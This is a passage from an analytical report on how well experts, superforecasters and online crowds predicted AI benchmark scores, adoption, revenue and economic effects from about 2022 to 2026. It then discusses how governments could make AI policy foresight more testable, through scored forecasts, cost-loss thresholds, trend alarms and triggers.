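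Whether forecasts were too high or too low also depended on the subject. Forecasters in a Metaculus tournament underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, measures of academic publishing and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. So it makes sense to test the two explanations separately on what AI can do, how much people use it, how much they pay for it and how it affects the economy.

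### What AI can do

Benchmark forecasts were already too low before the tournament. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked AI experts' and superforecasters' predictions of AI benchmark scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both groups' forecasts were systematically too low on benchmarks such as MATH, with actual scores in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions".

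LEAP, the institute's monthly expert panel, made the same mistake after ChatGPT. In mid-2025 the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, was 19%. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of experts expected at least 90% by then. The best score reached 94% in September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), in which Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panellist, graded 18 months of AI forecasts. Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel but had expected only 32% by the end of 2026.

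The panel did no better on programming. Experts surveyed in late 2025 expected the top score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult coding problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. The institute acknowledged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The score moves by almost seven points with each problem, which makes it hard to forecast but doesn't excuse an error of almost five years.

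In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI system can complete 80% of the time, as measured by the evaluator METR. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)).

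A less distinguished group did better. The website AI Digest recruited 421 people, largely through social media and its newsletter, to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the group's median forecasts with the results.

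| Benchmark | Best score around the end of 2024 | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Many respondents thought companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores on Cybench. The group seems to have judged benchmarks better than LEAP's experts did. Expecting human-level machines soon doesn't explain this, since members who expected them by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

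Todd attributes the low forecasts to people projecting the wrong trend. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd's forecasts often landed halfway between the faster and slower trends, and the faster one continued. Todd had also misread the percentages. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so small early gains mean more than they seem to.

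FrontierMath gives a rough test of this. Suppose a forecaster in mid-2025 had known only that the best score had risen from 2% at the end of 2024 to 19%. A straight line through those points passes 75% in early 2027, almost four years before the date the experts gave. On a logistic curve, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones grows by a constant factor in each period. That ratio had risen from 0.020 to 0.235 in half a year, a factor of 11.5, so the curve gives 73% at the end of 2025 and 97% by mid-2026. The first figure is far too high, since the actual score was about 40%, but the second is roughly right.

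So projecting the recent trend would have beaten the panel by a wide margin, but it was much harder to tell at the time which trend was the right one. The 2% leaves out OpenAI's o3 model, which had already brought the score to 24% by AI Digest's count. A forecaster who started from 24% would have seen no progress in the first half of 2025.

Mathematical research was harder to forecast because there was no data series to extend. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems as the most important open questions in the field, and mathematicians had solved one by 2025. The median LEAP expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving another, or substantially helping to, by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof from its AI agents that solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Live Science's *Why would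 you ruin your career?* (2026), the proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

The 20% is almost exactly what the base rate gives. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year, and at that rate the chance of at least one more in the 5.3 years to the end of 2030 is 1 − e^(−0.04 × 5.3), or 19%. The chance by the end of 2040 is 46%. The experts' forecast for 2030 is therefore about what you would get by assuming that mathematicians continue at the old pace and that AI helps with every solution.

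Other forecasts missed by more. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, did predict it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". But Schmidt had also invested in Forward, the maker of the failed CarePod, so one correct bold forecast is weak evidence that he predicts AI well.

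Base rates failed for research mathematics because forecasters could not tell from the pace of human mathematicians when a new kind of solver would arrive.

Forecasters had begun to raise their estimates of AI's importance before the Navier–Stokes result. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average started lower and rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

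### How much people use it

The experts' median forecasts for the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI were 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, as quoted in *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold. Todd puts the share at the end of 2025 at 5.7%, above the experts' forecast for that year.

This seems to be another underestimate, but the panellists were working from the outdated baseline of 2% instead of the corrected 4.1%. They therefore expected the share to double in about a year. It grew by about 40%, so they overestimated the growth even though their forecast of the share was too low. If they had seen the 4.1% figure and still expected a doubling, they would have forecast about 8% and missed by more. The 4.1% is the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%, so the true growth could be quite different.

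A forecast of no change from the corrected baseline would have missed by 1.6 points, while the panel missed by 1.7. Both misses are small compared with the panel's uncertainty, since the experts' combined forecasts for 2025 had a standard deviation of 5.7 points.

The 8% forecast for the end of 2027 still looks reasonable. If the share keeps growing as it did up to spring 2026, it will be 8% to 9% by then. Projecting from the lower August 2026 reading of 5.3% on Harvard University's tracker gives about 6%. Todd thinks a personal forecast of 12% by 2027 could still be on track, but the share would have to more than double in 16 months. Nothing in the series so far suggests that use at work has departed from its earlier trend, or that it is growing nearly as fast as benchmark scores.

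Self-driving taxis will be another test of adoption forecasts. They carried 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024. For the end of 2030, the median LEAP expert expects 20%, the median member of the public 12% and the median superforecaster 8%. The share would have to grow about 2.05-fold a year for six years to reach the expert forecast, and about 1.76-fold a year to reach the superforecaster one. Waymo's weekly paid rides also grew at a rate of about 1.76-fold a year between April 2025 and February 2026, though Waymo isn't the whole market and growth usually slows as a service gets bigger.

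The groups' forecasts differ widely here, and superforecasters again expect less change. That tendency made their benchmark forecasts less accurate, but it will have helped them on adoption if they are right.

### How much people pay for it

AI companies' revenue exceeded even enthusiasts' forecasts. The 421 respondents to AI Digest's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (the current rate of sales scaled to a full year) of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

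Part of the miss came from another outdated baseline. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to reach 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same multiple of $6.4 billion is $21.8 billion, which closes about 40% of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue.

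Trend extrapolation would not have eliminated the rest of the error. Epoch AI read respondents' reasons and found that many expected revenue to double or triple each year. From the correct baseline, that growth would give at most $19.2 billion, but revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

Projecting the new, faster growth would also have given too low a figure. From $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, growth of 4.8-fold a year gives about $76 billion by the end of July 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. Superforecasters were too low again, having expected the two companies to reach $90 billion by the end of the year.

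Revenue is therefore the best evidence, along with mathematics, for the view that base rates fail when a technology stops following past trends. Forecasters who extrapolated the most recent trend still guessed too low, because the growth rate itself kept rising. But this acceleration can't last long. Another two years of 4.8-fold annual growth would take revenue from $100 billion to $2.3 trillion, so a forecaster who learned from 2025 and 2026 to always guess higher would soon be badly wrong. Todd's forecast for 2026, of $225 billion across the leading companies, may already be too high.

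The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as sceptics predict. Epoch AI thinks its survey mostly supports this, with revenue as the possible exception. During 2025 AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold while the share of US work hours with AI grew by perhaps 40%, so a forecast of either one based on the other would have been wrong. The revenue comes from the whole world and includes use outside work. A small number of heavy users could also account for much of the spending, and software agents that run unattended for hours add to revenue without adding to anyone's hours of use.

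### Growth and jobs

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd counts this among the things they got right. Todd argued in a 2025 article that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and wrote in the same article that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while".

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effects on jobs appear "small and somewhat mixed", and that its effect on productivity growth also appears small. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most of their analysis dates from June 2026, when most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

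A forecaster who said in 2024 that AI wouldn't noticeably affect GDP by 2025 was right about the effect of using AI, but wrong if the forecast also covered the effect of building it. Carollo and colleagues describe a sharp rise in investment in data centres, which has pushed up the price of memory chips. The economist Jason Furman, whom Murphy and colleagues quote, estimated that AI-related investment and services made up 92% of the growth in US demand in the first half of 2025. After allowing for what people would otherwise have done with the money, he put the boom's contribution at roughly half of GDP growth.

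Forecasters also overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed academic economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected future GDP growth of 2.5% a year, above the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically project for the medium run. The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030, yet most kept their growth forecasts close to the historical trend. They cited base rates, slow adoption, an ageing population and the time that earlier general-purpose technologies took to affect the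 economy.

The researchers also asked for forecasts that assumed rapid progress. In that scenario, by 2030 AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks and match them on cost and reliability. They compress years of research into months or days, and outperform every freelance programmer and paralegal. Even then, the economists expected growth of only 3.5%, and the experts as a whole expected around 4%. But one extra percentage point of growth, sustained for 20 years, makes an economy about 21% larger. The experts also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

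Some theorists and company leaders have suggested much larger numbers than these. In some models of fully automated research, growth accelerates without limit. At the other extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu has estimated that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among experts about the long run was over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it was over how quickly such AI would arrive. The record since 2022 fits this. Forecasters were badly wrong about capabilities but roughly right about GDP and jobs, so a perfect capability forecast wouldn't have improved their economic forecasts and might have made them worse.

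But a few years is too short a test to show whose view of 2035 to trust, because people who expect human-level AI by 2030 also predicted little change by now. The economists could also be repeating the mistake that LEAP's experts made with the Millennium problems, by assuming the pace of past technologies even though AI could do the work of adopting itself.

### Company leaders and "AI 2027"

Todd finds that company leaders were almost the only forecasters who were too optimistic, "and only a little". If they say something will happen in six months, Todd suggests expecting it in six to 18.

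AI Forecast Ledger's unsigned scorecard, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), had settled five prominent public predictions by mid-August and marked one as a hit, which was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the 2025 mathematical olympiad. The four misses were Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, OpenAI chief Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, Anthropic chief Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, and AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's older prediction that radiologists would become obsolete. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are weak evidence of how accurate company leaders are in general.

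Todd and the ledger differ mainly in how they treat forecasts that come true late. The ledger marks a forecast wrong once its date passes, while Todd allows up to three times as long. Amodei's claim about code shows the difference. One LEAP expert called it "a fantastic dud", but Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions that September. The claim therefore came true about a year late for one AI company. As the expert quoted it, though, the claim was about all coding in the United States, which is a much harder target.

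Allowing three times as long also makes forecasts hard to disprove. Musk's December 2024 claim about AI surpassing any human had a one-year horizon, so under Todd's rule it would remain open until the end of 2027.

Todd also scored "AI 2027", a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research and progress then accelerates sharply. The project estimates that events so far have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, and Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. Its revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

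This is an impressive result for a scenario that many people thought extreme, but the estimate covers only its early part. The scenario was published in April 2025, and at 70% to 90% of its speed, an event it placed at the end of 2027 would arrive between spring 2028 and spring 2029. Its most dramatic claims are about what happens once AI automates its own development, and matching the pace of ordinary progress before then is only weak evidence for them. The forecasters also meant it as the single most likely path and gave later dates as their medians, so Todd's grade shows that they described the near term well, not that they expected everything to happen on schedule.

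Company leaders' record of forecasting AI capability doesn't carry over to their economic forecasts. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. A year later, the Federal Reserve economists found little effect on jobs, although the forecast runs until 2030. Todd's correction would push that deadline back as far as 2040, making the forecast too vague to help anyone decide how many workers to retrain.

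## What the record means for AI policy foresight

Governments use foresight, the organised study of possible futures, for decisions such as retraining workers. The OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries, also lists gaps in regulation as a use. Health ministries have to decide which AI systems to buy, and security officials want to prepare for harms before they happen. Officials rarely need to know the exact share of firms that will use AI in 2030, but they often need to know whether it will be high enough to make a rule, a purchase or a training scheme worthwhile.

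### What official documents commit to

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) describes five futures in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). They differ on six uncertainties, including capability, adoption and job losses, each scored from 1 to 5. Adoption scores 1 in "Slow Burn", where people and firms use AI regularly but mainly for certain tasks and with little autonomy, and 5 in "Transformation Economy". Officials test a policy against each future to find where it would fail.

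GO-Science treats the likelihood of each scenario as out of scope, and it chose the scenarios for variety. For the first set, in 2023, it combined the extremes of five uncertainties into 32 possible futures, cut the incoherent ones, and had experts vote for the five "most diverse and informative" of the 13 that remained. Variety is useful in a stress test, but readers have no basis for assuming that each scenario has a one-in-five chance.

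Departments can also lose some of the scenarios' variety when they adapt them. The Department of Health and Social Care kept three of the five, all with highly capable AI. It was probably right about capability, but it dropped Slow Burn, the scenario with the lowest adoption. Its test is therefore less likely to expose a plan that fails because hospitals and patients don't use the system, as happened with HealthSpot's booths.

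Almost nothing in the document can be scored. GO-Science says the scenarios aren't predictions. Its key findings do include some predictions, such as that AI capabilities "will continue to increase", but that one would be very hard to get wrong. The scenarios contain checkable details, such as a market correction in 2028, but don't give probabilities for them. They also assume that the UK government does nothing, so if a bad scenario doesn't happen, nobody can tell whether it was unlikely or policy prevented it.

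*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), describes four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It assigns them no probabilities, although the experts consulted mostly expected one of the two middle scenarios. It measures progress in each scenario by the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, that length was 26 minutes. If progress continues, the length doubles every seven months. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and if it accelerates, each takes 10% less time. If progress stalls, the length doubles once and then stops growing.

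The four paths give about 50 to 72 minutes for May 2026, while METR's result that month was 186 minutes. Hobbs and colleagues call their rates illustrative and were looking toward 2030, so one early result doesn't settle which path is closest. Still, even their fastest path was far too slow over its first nine months, which is the same kind of error that expert panels made, and readers can see this only because the paper includes the numbers.

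The European Commission (2024) used statistics to project that only 17% of EU businesses would use AI by 2030 under current trends. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, measured 13.5% in 2024 and 19.95% in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025), so the share passed the 2030 projection five years early. It had been 7.7% in 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Growth of about one percentage point a year from 2021 would have been enough to reach 17% by 2030, but the share rose by 6.5 points in 2025 alone.

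A new projection wouldn't be much safer. Continuing the average rise since 2021 gives 35% in 2030, continuing the latest year's rise gives 52%, and a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling gives 72%. But the Commission did commit to a level of adoption and a year, which neither scenario paper does.

| Document | Main evidence | Probabilities | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science | Scenarios and expert workshops | None | Hardly at all |
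| Hobbs and colleagues | Scenarios, interviews and trend projections | None | Only the projections |
| European Commission | Yearly statistics and a trend projection | None, a single number | Yes, every year |

None of these documents relies mainly on showcased pilots, so official practice is already better than that of many trend reports. Delay may be a bigger problem. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Clemence, Lopez and Kininmonth, 2026) reports what experts think AI adoption will do to the skills workers need. The research ran from November 2023 to March 2025, and the government published it in January 2026. In 2025, the share of EU firms using AI rose by almost half.

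### When a 5% forecast is enough

How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on what it would cost to be wrong. Suppose that preparing for an event costs C, and that preparing would avoid a loss of L if the event happens. If the event has probability p, preparing saves p × L on average, so it pays when:

p > C / L

Suppose a health ministry is considering a rule that hospitals must report every serious error involving an AI system. The rule would cost £1 million to run, and catching errors early would save £100 million if they became common. The cost-loss ratio (C/L) is 1%, so a 5% forecast that they will become common justifies the rule, which would save £5 million on average, before subtracting its cost.

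Suppose the ministry is also considering 50 enclosed AI kiosks at £100,000 each, or £5 million in total. If patients adopt them, having them early will save £10 million in clinic visits, so C/L is 50%. At a 5% chance of success, the average saving is £500,000, a tenth of the price. Even 25%, the most optimistic success rate in the record of similar booths, wouldn't justify buying them.

A smaller purchase might be worthwhile. Suppose a £100,000 trial of one kiosk would show reliably whether patients will use the rest, and buying the other 49 after a successful trial would still save £8 million. Those 49 would cost £4.9 million, so success would be worth £3.1 million, and the trial would be worth running if the chance of success were above about 3.2%. Real trials are less reliable, so the true threshold is higher.

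Any probability between 1% and 50% leads to the same decisions on the rule and the full purchase, so neither needs a precise forecast. Accuracy matters when forecasters' estimates fall on both sides of the threshold C/L. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the probability that AI would win an olympiad gold medal fell on opposite sides of 5%, so a plan with that threshold would have depended on which group officials believed.

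Events with a 5% forecast also sometimes happen. The blogger Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and that it solved one in September. If a government adopts 20 rules like the one on hospital errors, each against an independent 5% risk, it should expect about 19 to look like a waste of money. All 20 together would cost £20 million and save £100 million on average, so auditors who examine only the 19 would wrongly conclude that the policy wasted money.

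The hardest number to find is often L, the size of the loss. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. If such an event happens, the experts think there is a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031, which makes the chance by then about 16%. A safety programme that costs $200 million until 2031 and would prevent a tenth of the loss is worth its cost only if the loss would exceed about $13 billion. A $100 billion disaster would justify it easily, but an accident that killed 50 people and damaged little else probably wouldn't, at the values governments usually place on a life. The forecast covers both kinds of event, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to fund the programme.

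### Departures from trend as an alarm

Preparing early is less important if officials notice quickly that a forecast is going wrong. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, has tested a way to do this. An algorithm projects a measured series from its past values and gives a 95% confidence interval. People on CSET's forecasting site, Foretell, then predict the same number. CSET measures how surprising any value is by its trend departure:

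Trend departure = (value − projection) / width of the 95% interval

For US trade with China in 2020, the projection was $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide. The crowd expected $510 billion, which was 0.8 interval widths below the projection. The actual figure was $560 billion, or 0.5 widths below the projection. The crowd's error was therefore 0.3 widths, compared with 0.5 for the projection.

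Across 16 metrics, the crowd's average error was 0.34 and the projection's was 0.56. The crowd did better on 50% of the metrics and worse on 19%. CSET counted the other 31% as ties because the errors differed by less than 0.1. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Without the ties, the crowd won eight to three, and if each win were a coin flip, it would do at least that well about 11% of the time. Some questions stayed open during the period they covered, so some forecasters may have seen part of the answer. Twelve of the 16 metrics also departed noticeably from their trends. If many of them covered 2020, as the trade question did, the crowd had an advantage because it knew about the pandemic.

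The crowd did badly on the questions closest to AI adoption. Two of its biggest misses were about the Pentagon's spending on AI, which it expected to be well above trend but which came in below trend. Two more were about facial recognition, where it expected company funding and media controversy to stay on trend, but both fell significantly.

Despite these misses, a departure can be a useful alarm because officials only need it to decide when to look again. CSET treats a departure under 0.3 as no change and one over 1 as large, though it calls these boundaries arbitrary. A ministry could ask an analyst to investigate anything above 0.3 and reopen its plans at 1. It would also want to watch the actual figures. The share of EU firms using AI would have been 10.8% in 2024 if it had risen in a straight line from 7.7% in 2021 to the Commission's projected 17% in 2030. Eurostat measured 13.5%,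 which was reason enough to revisit the projection a year before it failed. A crowd might have raised the alarm sooner, with some risk of a false alarm.

Signals such as individual cases of AI use are useful because a warning that adoption has left its trend doesn't show the cause. In 2025 the most common use of AI among EU firms was analysing written language, at 11.8% of businesses, according to The Brussels Times. A few small firms reading contracts with a chatbot in 2023 couldn't have shown how far adoption would rise, but they would have given forecasters a good reason to distrust projections from a trend that began in 2021, before ChatGPT came out.

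### Forecasts that depend on a policy

Ministers usually want to know what will happen if they act. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if another event happens first. In its survey on major risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what cybercrime losses Americans would report to the FBI under different rates of AI progress. Those losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert expected $46 billion if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. At most one of these forecasts can be scored, because progress cannot be both slow and rapid.

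A conditional forecast can also be accurate and still mislead a minister. Suppose half of a country's regions have fast-growing industries and half don't. By 2030, 40% of firms in the growing regions will use AI, and 20% in the others, whatever the government does. Suppose the government opens AI training centres in 80% of the growing regions and 20% of the others. Average adoption will be 36% in regions with a centre and 24% in regions without one. An exact forecast of both averages will seem to show that the centres add 12 percentage points, although they have no effect.

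Alexander describes a partial fix, adding the other causes to the forecast. Comparing growing regions only with one another would show that the centres have no effect. Ten such yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team but manageable for an AI system. However, it is hard to know which variables to include. AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year ago. Its researchers are now using Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

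Governments can choose by lottery which regions get a training centre first. The regions still waiting would then show roughly what happens without one. Where a lottery is impossible, officials should treat a conditional forecast as a description of the places that tend to adopt a policy, and as only weak evidence of what the policy does.

### Reporting standards for horizon scanning

Horizon scanning, the part of official foresight that collects signals, is only starting to get the kind of reporting rules that medical reviews have had for years. In April 2026, Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Fairweather and colleagues published a prototype checklist for scans of new health technology in *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*. They work at the Innovation Observatory in Newcastle, the UK's national horizon scanning centre. They adapted a checklist for research reviews and tested a draft on 17 of the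 centre's own reports from 2017 to 2024.

All 17 scans included a rationale. But only 38% of the reports that should have given a full search strategy did, and the same share discussed the limits of their methods. None assessed how certain the evidence was, and none gave a registration or protocol, which would let readers check whether the criteria changed during the scan. Some of the omissions shared by all the scans are understandable, because a device in early development may have no trial results to assess.

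The most useful checklist items cover what the scanners left out. One is the number of records they found and the number of technologies they kept, which 81% of the reports gave. Another is a list of technologies that nearly qualified, with reasons for rejecting them, which only 9% included. The checklist makes this list optional. That seems a mistake, because the list would let somebody check later whether the scanners had picked well.

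The checklist also has no item on what became of the technologies in earlier scans. One could easily be added, because the checklist already prompts scanners to consider sorting technologies into emerging, transitional and imminent, according to how close they are to market. Labelling a technology "imminent" is a forecast, so if a scan in 2026 puts 40 devices in that category, the centre could report in 2029 how many had reached patients.

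Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues present the checklist as a prototype and plan to put it to outside experts. It standardises how a scan is described, but does not ensure that the scan's findings are accurate.

### What governments could change

For pilots that governments fund themselves, the easiest reform is to report each example alongside the number of similar pilots tried. A ministry could register each pilot at launch, with its cost, its target and a date for checking whether anyone still uses it. After a few years, an official considering an AI check-in system could look up how many earlier ones had lasted. The register wouldn't cover private pilots, though.

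Forecasts with dates take more work than they seem to. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because the company had already released the models, though a minister who wanted to know whether governments would start blocking AI models might reasonably think that one had.

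Any office that already publishes forecasts could publish scores for them with little extra work. EPR's *2026 State of the Digital Decade Report Shows Progress* reports that the Commission's 2026 package forecasts 68.48% of Europeans will have basic digital skills by 2030, against a target of 80%. Giving two decimal places implies far more accuracy than the AI projection had. A range would represent the uncertainty better, and printing each old forecast next to the latest figure would show readers how wide that range should be.

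All of this needs regular surveys, and yearly ones may be too infrequent for AI. The surveys also need to cover each country separately. In 2025, 42% of businesses in Denmark used AI, compared with 5.2% in Romania, so an accurate forecast for the EU as a whole wouldn't help either government much.

Governments can also replace some forecasts with surveys by setting a trigger, a rule that starts a policy when a measure reaches a set level. Suppose a government wants extra training places ready when 40% of firms use AI, and colleges need 18 months to create them. At the EU's latest pace of 6.5 points a year, the share would rise by almost 10 points in those 18 months, so the trigger should be about 30%. If growth speeds up, the places will be late, but probably by less than if officials had relied on a forecast from five years earlier.

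Triggers depend on the survey staying the same. A trigger set at 15% of US firms would have gone off in late 2025 only because the Census Bureau reworded its question. Officials could avoid this by continuing to ask some firms the old question for a few rounds, or by requiring two different measures to agree. Triggers also don't help with a sudden disaster, because the harm happens before the measure moves. For those risks, governments still have to compare p with C/L.

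### Whether scoring discourages imagination

Many futurists say that foresight need not be accurate to be useful. A stronger objection to scoring foresight is that scoring would make it worse. People who know they will be scored may stick to safe predictions about things surveys measure and leave out the strange possibilities governments most need to hear about.

The Brier score doesn't penalise imagination. Suppose a team lists 20 unlikely developments and gives each a 5% chance, and one of them happens. The team's score is 0.0475. A cautious team that gave all 20 no chance would score 0.05, which is slightly worse. A department that wanted to reward imagination more could use the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who gave no chance to something that then happens.

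But a team that never lists the 20 developments gets no score, so listing nothing is still the safest choice. Graders can correct for this by counting omissions, as Jeffrey Funk did when he looked for successful technologies missing from *MIT Technology Review*'s lists. It also helps to write scenarios before estimating probabilities. GO-Science could write its scenarios as freely as it does now, then ask separate forecasters for the probability of a dozen dated events in them, such as more than half of UK firms using AI by the end of 2028.

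Scenarios are a good way to think about questions that will never have a number attached, such as whether people will trust a doctor who defers to a machine. The harder obstacle to publishing probabilities may be political. If GO-Science put a 10% chance on mass unemployment, newspapers would report that the government expects it, and ministers would have to explain what they were doing about it.
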